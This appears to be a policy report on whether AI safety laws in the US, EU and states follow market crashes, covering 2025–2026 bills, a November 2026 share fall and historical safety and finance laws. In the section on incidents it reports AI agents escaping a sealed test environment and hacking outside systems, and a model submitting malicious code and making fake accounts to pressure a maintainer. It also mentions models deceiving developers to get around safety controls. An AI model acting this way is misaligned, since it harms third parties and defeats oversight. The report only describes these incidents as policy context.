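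Senators voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. The margin overstates support for AI safety law. Cruz, who had backed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had tried to negotiate a shorter ban, turned against it because it might have blocked laws protecting children and musicians. Republican governors and dozens of attorneys general objected to losing state powers. The vote protected frontier safety laws along with many other kinds of law that were more popular.

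Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass preemption, this time in the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump instead issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list laws it considered too burdensome. The order also put some broadband funding at risk. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week later. The order did lead to pressure on other kinds of AI law. Lau and colleagues reported that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement suggesting that Colorado's law against AI discrimination might expose companies to federal liability.

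### Federal bills in 2026

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, made the first serious federal proposal for compulsory AI testing. Their bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers above a set computing threshold to take part before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Senate had not voted on it a year later.

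On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Two days later the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks covering catastrophic risks, defined by California's thresholds of 50 people harmed or $1 billion in damage. They could be liable for up to $1 million a day.

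In exchange, the draft would override state laws on model development for three years. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that it turned the floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. Industry and labour groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

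Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, with two co-sponsors from each party. The bill scales duties to the developer's size and includes independent audits and incident reporting, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). It also keeps the draft's single national standard in place of state rules. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, judged the bill better than the draft but in need of "critical changes".

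The Senate negotiators went further in September. Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a duty of care that would require companies to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises these terms from a Reuters report based on aides and a lobbyist. The senators had published no text and still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. The draft would have overridden state laws.

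This offer divided the people who most wanted a safety law. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups asked Senate leaders for binding standards and compulsory independent audits, but insisted that states keep the right to pass stricter rules. The signatories included all three groups that had sponsored SB 1047 in California, one of them now called Encode AI. They were close to getting in Washington the kind of power that Newsom had vetoed, but they would lose the state laws they had won since.

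House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week break that runs past the election. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX" and wrote that President Xi Jinping had promised not to stand in AI's way (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate.

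Meanwhile, the Trump administration was restricting models without new laws. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models and lifted them around the end of the month. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved partners for about two weeks. Officials insisted that companies took part in such reviews voluntarily. These actions don't count as safety laws under this report's definition, but they show that the White House objected less to control over releases than to binding rules written by Congress or the states.

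### Did incidents move lawmakers?

Companies disclosed several alarming incidents during this debate. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion before it knew who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said that the intruder was an agent using two of its models. During a test for which OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards, the agent had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into several outside systems. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

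Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the Hugging Face break-in in the announcement of the FRONTIER Act, two days after OpenAI's admission. This documents a link between the break-in and the bill, but the break-in probably had little influence on the bill's contents. The main duties were already in the June draft. The printed text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is dated 22 July, one day after the admission, and another sponsor, Scott Peters, credited the changes since June to researchers and civil society groups.

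It is harder to tell what prompted the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such a switch is meant for situations like an agent escaping from its developer, but bills usually take longer than two days to write, so the sponsors had probably started earlier.

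The clearest effect came in September, when Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders demanding a vote on their year-old bill. They cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked public websites. In the week before the letter, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had said publicly that they feared their own products threatened humanity. The hacking drew attention to a remedy that already existed, as the Armagh collision had done for the railway inspectors' recommendations. Unlike the collision, the hacking killed nobody, and Congress held no vote on the bill before the election.

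The timing makes it plausible that the incidents influenced the Senate draft, but does not establish it. The June House draft gave no power to block a model's release, and Senate negotiators were discussing such a power by September. But Cruz described those talks as concerning biological and nuclear threats, not agents escaping control. The two drafts also had different authors, and the administration had shown in June that it could hold models back.

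Neither of the other two episodes has a documented link to any bill before the election. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran an exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found that no harm resulted. It published its account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, in October, when the House was away and the main American bills were already in circulation.

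The rise in cyberattacks by people using AI agents came later still. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that attacks had risen markedly since September (CyberScoop, November 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, November 2026, *Double Trouble*). These attacks may influence later laws but cannot explain drafts written between June and September.

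The incidents had even less influence on the enacted laws. California and New York had finished theirs in 2025, and Pritzker signed the Illinois law ten days before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. The European Commission gained the power to fine model makers days after the break-in, on a date the EU had set in 2024. An association of smaller European technology companies called the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence" and complained that Europe had responded to the break-in with silence.

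### Scoring the laws of the boom

All four enacted laws pass the content test because they require developers to address physical or catastrophic dangers. Whether they pass the timing test depends on which surge AI belongs to. If AI is part of the computing surge, as Perez holds, all four pass, but so would any law made since 2007. If AI has its own surge, all four fail because they were made during its installation period.

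The laws technically pass the order test for the crash of 2008 because they came after it, but nothing in the record suggests that lawmakers were still reacting to a banking collapse 16 or more years earlier. They fail the test for an AI crash because there had not been one. Supporters wrote the laws, and companies bargained over them, while AI investment was rising.

The record does support a weaker version of the forecast, that booms weaken safety laws. The American evidence for this is good. Newsom and Hochul removed the strongest duties in their states, and Congress did not act, in a period when politicians cited the industry's success or the race with China as reasons for restraint. The European evidence is less good, since the Commission received its power under the AI Act to seek a model's withdrawal from the market on schedule, though it had not yet tested that power against a company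 that refused to cooperate.

### A reply open to Perez

Perez could answer that isolated laws during installation do not contradict her theory, because new rules and institutions can appear as local experiments while finance still dominates. In this view, the turning point comes when governments combine them into a system that covers the whole economy. This would match her description of the EU's Green Deal and the American climate law of 2022 as patches on an old framework. SB 53 would then be one such experiment, and a later national law could adopt its terms.

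There is some evidence that later AI safety legislation builds on earlier laws. New York borrowed much of California's text, and Obernolte and Trahan used California's revenue threshold and definition of catastrophe in a draft meant to replace the state laws. They made this attempt during the boom, however, so efforts to combine the rules began without a crash. The EU had already put its rules for 27 countries into a single act in 2024.

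The reply can also be made to fit any result, because its defenders can call any early law an experiment and any later one a combination. To use it in a forecast, one must specify in advance what would count as the finished system. For the United States, a reasonable choice is a federal law that requires developers to accept testing and lets the government block the release of a dangerous model. Congress had passed no such law by 2 November 2026. This is consistent with the reply but is weak evidence for it, since many bills fail in Congress in any year.

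British railways are an older test of the same idea. Parliament had made its early experiments in railway safety by 1842, before the railway mania, but it added no safety powers at the turning point of 1848–50.

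## The US election and the fall in AI shares, November 2026

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. Two days later, chip makers' shares had their worst day in more than six years. If that fall proves to be the crash of an AI surge, the turning point has just begun, and safety laws should soon become easier to pass. But many investors sold because of the election, so the prospect of new rules seems to have come before the fall.

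### From the October record to the December fall

The Nasdaq Composite reached a record on 6 October and began to slide mid-month. The day after the election, it rose 1.44% and the Dow gained 1,569 points, according to *Massive tech sell-off wipes $2.5 trillion from the stock market*, a CNN report reprinted by KSL. Shares in chip makers and data centre builders were already falling that day.

On 5 November the selling spread to almost everything. The Nasdaq lost 5.5%, the Dow fell 1,833 points, Nvidia fell 9.3% and its rival AMD fell 17%. Reports differ on the size of the loss. KSL puts it at $2.5 trillion for the Nasdaq Composite. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) gives the same figure for the Nasdaq 100, which includes only the Composite's largest companies. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, reported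 a loss of more than $3 trillion by midday, so $2.5 trillion may be too low for the Composite.

| Date | Nasdaq Composite close | Below the October record |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | about 27,600 | |
| 3 November (election day) | about 25,370 | 8% |
| 4 November | about 25,740 | 7% |
| 5 November | 24,315 | 12% |
| 6 November | 24,579 | 11% |
| 11 November | 25,466 | 8% |
| 4 December | 24,187 | 12% |

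About two-thirds of the index's fall between 6 October and 5 November happened before the election results came in, based on approximate figures calculated from the percentage changes that news agencies reported. By 11 November the Nasdaq was back at roughly its election-day level.

AI shares fell again in mid-November and jumped on 23 November, when Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Choe (2026) wrote in *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* that the jump "quickly fizzled" the next day. Anthropic, which had just gone public, fell below its offering price. On 4 December the Nasdaq dropped another 2.4% and closed lower than it had on 5 November.

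### Why investors sold

Investors most often attributed the plunge to the expectation that states would limit data centre construction. Texas, where Google, Meta, Oracle and OpenAI have invested heavily, elected Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had campaigned for a temporary ban on new data centres and an end to some of their tax breaks. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the American capacity due in 2028 at risk. Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology shares, expected companies to cancel at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres they had planned.

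High interest rates were hurting the industry before the election. The yield on ten-year government bonds, which influences what companies pay to borrow, had topped 5.30% in October. It then fell to 4.84% on 5 November, so interest rates explain the October slide in AI shares better than they explain that day's plunge.

Expensive borrowing matters most to "neoclouds", companies that take on debt to buy AI chips and rent them out. By 5 November the cost of insuring $100 of debt from CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, had reached a record of about $12.70 a year. Six days later CoreWeave reported a smaller loss than analysts had forecast and said it was due to receive about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits. Its shares rose 24.7% and helped lift the rest of the industry, according to Associated Press' *AI stocks rebound, and Wall Street nearly returns to where it was* (2026).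 The political outlook had not changed that week, so fears about funding must have caused a good part of the earlier selling.

Doubts about revenue were more important in December. OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target, according to media reports cited in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell partly because some of its most advanced chips had ended up in China and a report suggested that it would miss a deadline for filing its accounts.

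These explanations are mostly guesses that traders and analysts made within hours, and they overlap. A company with heavy debts and half-built data centres has the most to lose from a pause in construction, higher interest rates or a customer that cannot pay.

### Data centre limits and safety law

Press reports often used "regulation" for both rules on the AI industry and rules on data centre development. Reuters' *Wall Street stocks in relief rally after heavy AI-related selloff* (2026) attributed the selloff to fears of tighter American rules for the AI industry. The headline of Compton (2026), *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns*, suggests the same, but the summary below it refers to data centre development. A limit on where companies may build data centres, or a rule that they must pay for power grid upgrades, is not a safety law.

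The pattern of losses suggests that investors mainly feared limits on building data centres. If they had mainly feared rules on testing or releasing models, shares in companies that develop advanced models should have been among the worst hit. Instead, shares in Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta rose sharply on 4 November, because some investors thought that limits on construction would leave the companies with more cash. Alphabet fell 2.2% the next day, while an index of chip makers fell about 12%. The comparison leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were still private companies on 5 November and had no share price.

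Analysts also talked mostly about governors and state legislatures, which influence building permits and tax breaks. AsiaOne's *AI stocks halt their brutal, worldwide sell-off* (2026) mentioned Trump's veto as a possible limit on federal efforts to rein in the industry. No report from that week cites the FRONTIER Act or any other safety bill as the reason for the selling.

### What voters objected to

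The ballot measures were also about data centres. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) gives CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, November 2026). Opponents there and elsewhere complained of utility bills, water use and air pollution. Some people may have voted against data centres because they fear dangerous AI, but we cannot tell from the results how many did.

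In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*). This is strong evidence that AI mattered in the election, but the question asked about AI and data centres together, so the answers do not show how many voters were worried about electricity bills, jobs or catastrophic risk.

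Opinion polls show public concern about AI safety. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% wanted safety guardrails and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

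The 91% figure probably overstates the political pressure, because respondents can agree to "guardrails" without giving anything up or saying which rules they want. A majority this large can still make it risky for a politician to oppose every safety bill. The public was worried in the September and October polls, when AI shares were at or near their record, so a crash did not cause the concern.

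### Proposals for the new Congress

On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs (Democrat, California), Celeste Maloy (Republican, Utah) and Don Beyer (Democrat, Virginia) published an outline of a SAFE AI Act, though they had not yet finished the text of the bill. It would require AI developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations. It would also give the government emergency authority to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", meaning that states could still pass stronger laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

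Lori Trahan, who introduced the FRONTIER Act with Jay Obernolte in July, also revised it in November. The July version would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would receive incident reports and license the outside auditors. Developers would have to report events including stolen model weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules, so a law passed in early 2027 would not take full effect until late that year.

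Trahan has less reason to accept the July bill's override of state rules now that her party is about to control the House. Her original bill was still in committee in late 2026 and will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January.

Senate Democrats disagreed about how to organise the work. John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee, a special panel devoted to one subject. He proposed it in a letter to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging Schumer for the leadership. In the letter, he also suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human control (Office of Senator John Hickenlooper, 2026).

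Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of both houses, together with more oversight by existing committees. He also wanted mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies and legal liability for the harm their products cause (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). A new committee could give senators expertise they lack, but also a reason to postpone votes on bills that colleagues have already written. Hickok and Rotenberg wanted the next majority leader to conduct the Senate's work on AI in public, because Schumer had conducted much of it behind closed doors as majority leader in 2023.

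The Senate passed an energy bill on 20 November that affects the AI industry. It makes power projects easier to build and includes provisions on data centres and electricity customers, according to More Than Just Parks' *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*. The bill won votes from both parties and went to the House. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, plans a separate "mega" bill for 2027 on data centres' electricity costs, water use and secrecy, Broadband Breakfast reported. Congress may therefore consider limits on data centres separately from AI safety regulation, and could easily pass the limits without the regulation.

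### The obstacles in 2027

Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats. With 56, they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and at least 11 to override a presidential veto. Popli (2026) reported in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* that Van Hollen wants to change Senate procedures so that powerful companies cannot stall bills indefinitely. Changing the procedures could lower the 60-vote threshold, but not the threshold for overriding a veto, because the Constitution sets it.

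Trump is unlikely to sign a bill like the SAFE AI outline as it stands. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expected "stiff opposition" from his administration. The outline would leave state AI laws in place, but Trump favours overriding them, as his December 2025 order showed.

The most likely compromise is the one senators were discussing in September, in which the federal government would gain power over model releases and states would lose power to regulate. The election may have made this deal more attractive to companies, because Democratic governors could now sign more state laws. It may also have made Democrats less willing to accept the deal, because they can expect to pass those laws without Congress. More states could adopt laws like California's in 2027 even if Congress does nothing.

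### Regulation before the crash

Any AI safety law that Congress passes in 2027 will fail the order test on when the campaign started, because the campaign began before AI shares fell. Obernolte and Trahan published their first draft in June. On 16 September Trahan and Beyer led members of both parties in asking House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a select committee on 29 September (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). The Nasdaq reached its record a week later.

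The reasons politicians gave after the election were also about AI, not lost savings. Jacobs cited models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. Beyer cited recent incidents and experts' warnings. Hickenlooper wrote about jobs, energy bills, water, inequality and the risk of a catastrophe. Perez would recognise the complaint about inequality, but she expects a crash to come before the pressure for reform. In 2026, voters had turned against the industry while its shares were still close to their peak.

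The events of 3 to 5 November reverse her sequence, because expected rules moved share prices. But the rules investors feared were mostly limits on construction, so these events are weak evidence about how safety law affects prices.

The October slide could also mean that investors were already losing confidence because of interest rates and debt, and that the election only gave them a reason to sell sooner. On this view, the crash began on 6 October for the financial reasons that Perez describes, and the serious legislation will come after it. Her sequence would then hold for the laws themselves, but not for the campaign behind them. This view also cannot explain the election result. A fall of 8% from a record, after a year of repeated swings, is unlikely to have decided races across the country when the economy was still adding jobs.

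### Whether this is a crash

By 4 December the fall was too small to count as a crash in Perez's sense. The Nasdaq was 12% below its record, compared with 78% after March 2000. It had already fallen more than 10% from its high by March 2026 and nearly did so again in late July, recovering to new records both times. Anyone who used Perez's theory to declare a turning point in March would have been wrong within three months. Ed Yardeni, who runs a research firm, welcomed the November fall, telling CNN that it was "better to let air come out of the AI bubble than let it burst."

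The wider economic evidence was also mixed. Ives still expected the largest technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion on capital projects in 2027. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November after adding 144,000 in October, but unemployment fell to 4%, and the Associated Press noted in *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) that most companies' profits were healthy. Neoclouds looked much more like they were in a crash. By 5 November, CoreWeave's shares had fallen 76% from their June 2025 peak. A crash can start with the weakest borrowers, as it did with the holding companies that failed after 1929, but such borrowers also fail in ordinary downturns.

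### What to watch in 2027

The crash reading would become more plausible if AI shares kept falling for most of 2027, a large neocloud or its lenders defaulted, and companies cut their spending enough to cause a recession. The forecast about safety law would also gain support only if Congress then passed a law that requires testing and lets the government block a dangerous model. In addition, politicians who had resisted such a law in 2026, especially Republican senators or Trump, would have to change sides and cite the losses or the industry's disgrace as a reason. Without that evidence, the new Democratic majorities would be a simpler explanation for the law.

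A federal safety law would count against the forecast if it passed while AI shares were recovering or within weeks of a serious AI accident. So would a long slump in which Congress regulated only the industry's finances. Van Hollen's plan already includes more oversight of how AI companies raise money, so a finance law could pass quickly if a neocloud's failure hurt pension funds or banks.

In a slump, AI developers might also say they cannot afford safety rules, as American railroads did after 1893. If Congress weakened or delayed its bills in response, the crash would have made safety law harder to pass.

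## What opened the way to regulation across the cases

Whether the fall in AI shares should change forecasts of AI safety regulation depends on how often safety laws have followed market crashes. Each railway, car and internet law had its own causes, but if crashes matter, we should see a pattern when we compare the dates of all the laws.

The table lists the main laws, from the railways to AI, on finance and physical danger, plus the American drug law of 1938 and two more finance laws. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 stopped ordinary banks from selling new issues of shares and bonds. According to Hail's *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 followed widespread bankruptcies. The crash years are 1793, 1847, 1893, 1929, 2000 and 2008.

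| Year | Law | Years since last crash | Immediate trigger | Governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1838 | Steamboat Act (US) | 45 | Boiler explosions | Safety |
| 1840 | Railway Regulation Act (UK) | 47 | Traders' complaint about monopoly | Safety |
| 1842 | Railway Regulation Act (UK) | 49 | Limits of the 1840 Act | Safety |
| 1844 | Joint Stock Companies Act (UK) | 51 | Business failures | Finance |
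| 1852 | Steamboat Act (US) | 5 | Explosions and fires | Safety |
| 1882 | Electric Lighting Act (UK) | 35 | Spread of electric lighting | Safety, in part |
| 1889 | Regulation of Railways Act (UK) | 42 | Armagh collision | Safety |
| 1893 | Safety Appliance Act (US) | 46 (signed before the 1893 crash) | Railway workers' deaths | Safety |
| 1933 | Securities Act (US) | 4 | Crash and slump | Finance |
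| 1933 | Glass-Steagall Act (US) | 4 | Crash and slump | Finance |
| 1934 | Securities Exchange Act (US) | 5 | Crash and slump | Finance |
| 1935 | Holding Company Act (US) | 6 | Insull's collapse | Finance |
| 1935 | Motor Carrier Act (US) | 6 | Competition among carriers | Safety, in part |
| 1938 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (US) | 9 | Mass poisoning | Safety |
| 1966 | Vehicle Safety Act (US) | 37 | Rising road deaths, then a scandal | Safety |
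| 2002 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | 2 | Enron and WorldCom frauds | Finance |
| 2010 | Dodd-Frank Act (US) | 2 | Banking collapse | Finance |
| 2022 | Digital Services Act (EU) | 14 | Harm on large platforms | Safety, in part |
| 2023 | Online Safety Act (UK) | 15 | A teenager's suicide | Safety |
| 2024 | AI Act (EU) | 16 | Commission plan, then ChatGPT | Safety |
| 2025 | SB 53 (California) | 17 | Expert report after a veto | Safety |
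| 2025 | RAISE Act (New York) | 17 | No single event | Safety |
| 2026 | AI Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | 18 | Other states' laws | Safety |

The median finance law came four years after a crash, and the median safety law 17 or 18 years after one. The 1844 company law is the only clear exception among the finance laws. Three safety laws came within ten years of a crash. Two were New Deal laws, and the third was the American steamboat law of 1852, which followed a crash in British railway shares.

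None of the larger laws on prices, competition and privacy, such as the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 and the GDPR, came within five years of these crashes either. This fits poorly with Perez's expectation that turning points bring rules on monopolies.

### How many laws would fall near a crash by chance

Some laws would closely follow a crash even if lawmakers ignored crashes altogether. The five-year periods after the crashes of 1847, 1893, 1929, 2000 and 2008 cover 25 of the 187 years from 1840 to 2026. The ten-year periods cover 48 years rather than 50 because the last two overlap.

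| Window after each crash | Share of years, 1840–2026 | Safety laws inside | Finance laws inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 25 of 187 (13%) | 1 of 15 (7%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Ten years | 48 of 187 (26%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |

By chance, two of the 15 safety laws would fall in the five-year windows and about four in the ten-year windows. The actual counts were slightly lower. Finance laws fell in the five-year windows about five times as often as expected by chance.

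These percentages are only a rough guide, because the sample is small and made up of hand-picked, famous laws. A full list of statutes might look different. The laws are also not independent, since one crash and one president account for four of the seven finance laws. Counting those four as a single episode leaves four episodes, three of them inside the five-year windows. That would still happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

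The choice of crashes matters too. Starting in 1840 leaves out the steamboat law of 1838, which Congress passed a year after a panic. A version more favourable to the crash theory starts in 1838 and adds the panics of 1837, 1873, 1890 and 1907. The five-year windows then cover 23% of the years and contain 5 of the 16 safety laws (31%). If the laws were timed at random, at least 5 would fall in the windows more than a quarter of the time.

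A sample of 15 laws could easily miss a weak effect, though probably not a strong one. If a crash doubled the yearly rate of safety laws for five years, there would be only about a 10% chance that at most one of the 15 fell in the original windows.

### Why crashes bring financial law

The legal historian Stuart Banner found the same link over a longer period. In *What Causes New Securities Regulation?*, he argues that crashes, not new technology, led to new rules. In eighteenth-century England, Parliament considered new rules on share trading only after prices had been falling for some time, and New York passed the first significant American law after the crash of 1792. The telegraph and telephone transformed share trading without prompting any burst of new rules.

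Banner argues that, since the 1690s, people in Britain and America have consistently suspected share traders of cheating, manipulating politicians and producing nothing useful. These suspicions do not become law while prices rise, because too many people are making money, but many of the market's defenders become critics when prices fall. He calls this a general trend with exceptions in both directions.

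This mechanism applies poorly to safety law. A crash turns investors against speculation, but the main opponents of a rule on brakes or AI testing are the companies that would have to pay for it, and they still oppose it after their shares fall. Rising prices also did not keep people's worries about AI in check before November 2026. If Banner's account is right, the sign to watch is how many ordinary savers lose money on AI shares, and the expected result is rules on lending and the sale of shares.

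Scandals may trigger regulation more than falling prices do. Hail and his colleagues built a timeline of more than 2,000 corporate scandals in 26 countries over two centuries and found that scandals helped to forecast regulation, but regulation also helped to forecast later scandals. Sarbanes-Oxley fits the scandal explanation well, since it came much sooner after WorldCom's admission than after the peak in share prices.

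Financial reforms also tend to fade, a pattern the Columbia law professor John Coffee calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), Coffee argues that banks usually win because they are few and organised, while investors are numerous and scattered. A crisis lets an ambitious politician organise the investors, and a law passes. Then attention moves on and the banks regain the advantage.

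*The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) compares how long reforms survived. The American laws of the 1930s went largely unchanged for about 50 years, while Dodd-Frank had a few years at most before Congress and the regulators began to cut it back. Regulators drafted Dodd-Frank's rules on bankers' pay but never adopted them. Coffee suggests that the villains of 1929 were more vivid and fitted the reforms better. Few voters have a view on the exact size at which a bank needs closer supervision. Enforcement can also fade. Research described by Oxford Law Blogs (2018), which used Ontario's securities regulator as a proxy for Canada, found that enforcement rose after the 2008 crisis and then declined.

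AI safety regulation shares the weakness Coffee describes, because catastrophic risk is also abstract and spread thinly over everyone. The EU has already postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems, although Coffee thought European law was safer from such retreats because no single party or leader controls Brussels.

Some older safety laws grew stronger instead. Congress replaced the weak steamboat law of 1838 with a stricter one, and in 1962 it required drug makers to prove their products work, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad. Further accidents kept legislators aware of the danger. Coffee's account suggests watching what happens after an AI law is signed, such as the regulator's budget and any delay in its deadlines.

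### Accidents and ready remedies

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, gives a more general account of timing. Kingdon argued that three things develop largely separately: officials come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and the political mood or the people in power change. In his account, a policy window opens briefly when all three come together, and someone he called a policy entrepreneur has to be ready to push a proposal through.

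Most of the safety laws fit this description. The Armagh collision changed the politics around a remedy railway inspectors had long had ready, and in 1966 a huge Democratic majority took up research on car accidents that had been under way for years.

Kingdon's account fits almost any law after the fact, because one can call the politics favourable if a bill passed and unfavourable if it failed. To forecast with it, one has to judge the politics before the vote, for example by counting likely votes and considering whether the president would sign.

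In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals a risk of greater harm, and that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. He found that such events matter most when an organised group of specialists is there to use them. The United States had such a group for earthquakes but largely lacked one for hurricanes. The *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill of March 1989 ended a deadlock of more than a decade over oil spill liability, and Congress passed a law in August 1990.

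Accidents predict regulation less reliably than these examples suggest. Only four of the 16 safety laws in the table came within a year of a mass death: the steamboat laws of 1838 and 1852, the British railway law of 1889 and the drug law of 1938. Many disasters, including the *Lucy Walker* explosion of 1844 and the road deaths of the 1930s, led to no prompt law. A fair test would list disasters first and then count how many led to laws, rather than rely on famous cases.

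In September 2026 Congress had a problem and several bills to address it, but not enough political agreement to pass one. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive because President Trump still opposed regulation. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to require AI companies to have a "kill switch" under their own control. He planned to pass the bill through a procedure that any one senator can block, and he called a broader bill impossible before the election. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks between Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had stopped and that no committee vote was possible before the election. A Republican objection also blocked an AI safety bill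 from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

A forecaster using Kingdon's account should therefore watch for whichever condition for regulation is missing. At the end of 2026, that was a president willing to sign a bill or enough Republican senators to override a veto.

The proposals may have been less ready than they looked. The policy analyst Anton Leicht argued in the summer of 2025 that nobody could yet say what a comprehensive AI law should contain. In *A Moving Target*, he points out that the AI Act's drafters kept targeting the technology of the day, first finished products and then the computing power used in training, and that the technology changed each time. He also thinks modest proposals make bad politics, because a politician who calls AI the riskiest technology in history looks odd proposing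 a reporting rule. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. Discussing the California, New York and Illinois laws, it argues that mandatory transparency is the right start when technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

The three state laws consist mostly of disclosure duties, which supports AEI's view of what can pass. Leicht may still be right about what would attract a champion in Congress. He adds that an attractive proposal can sometimes widen the policy window, so a good draft can be worth writing before it has any prospect of passing.

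### The drug law of 1938

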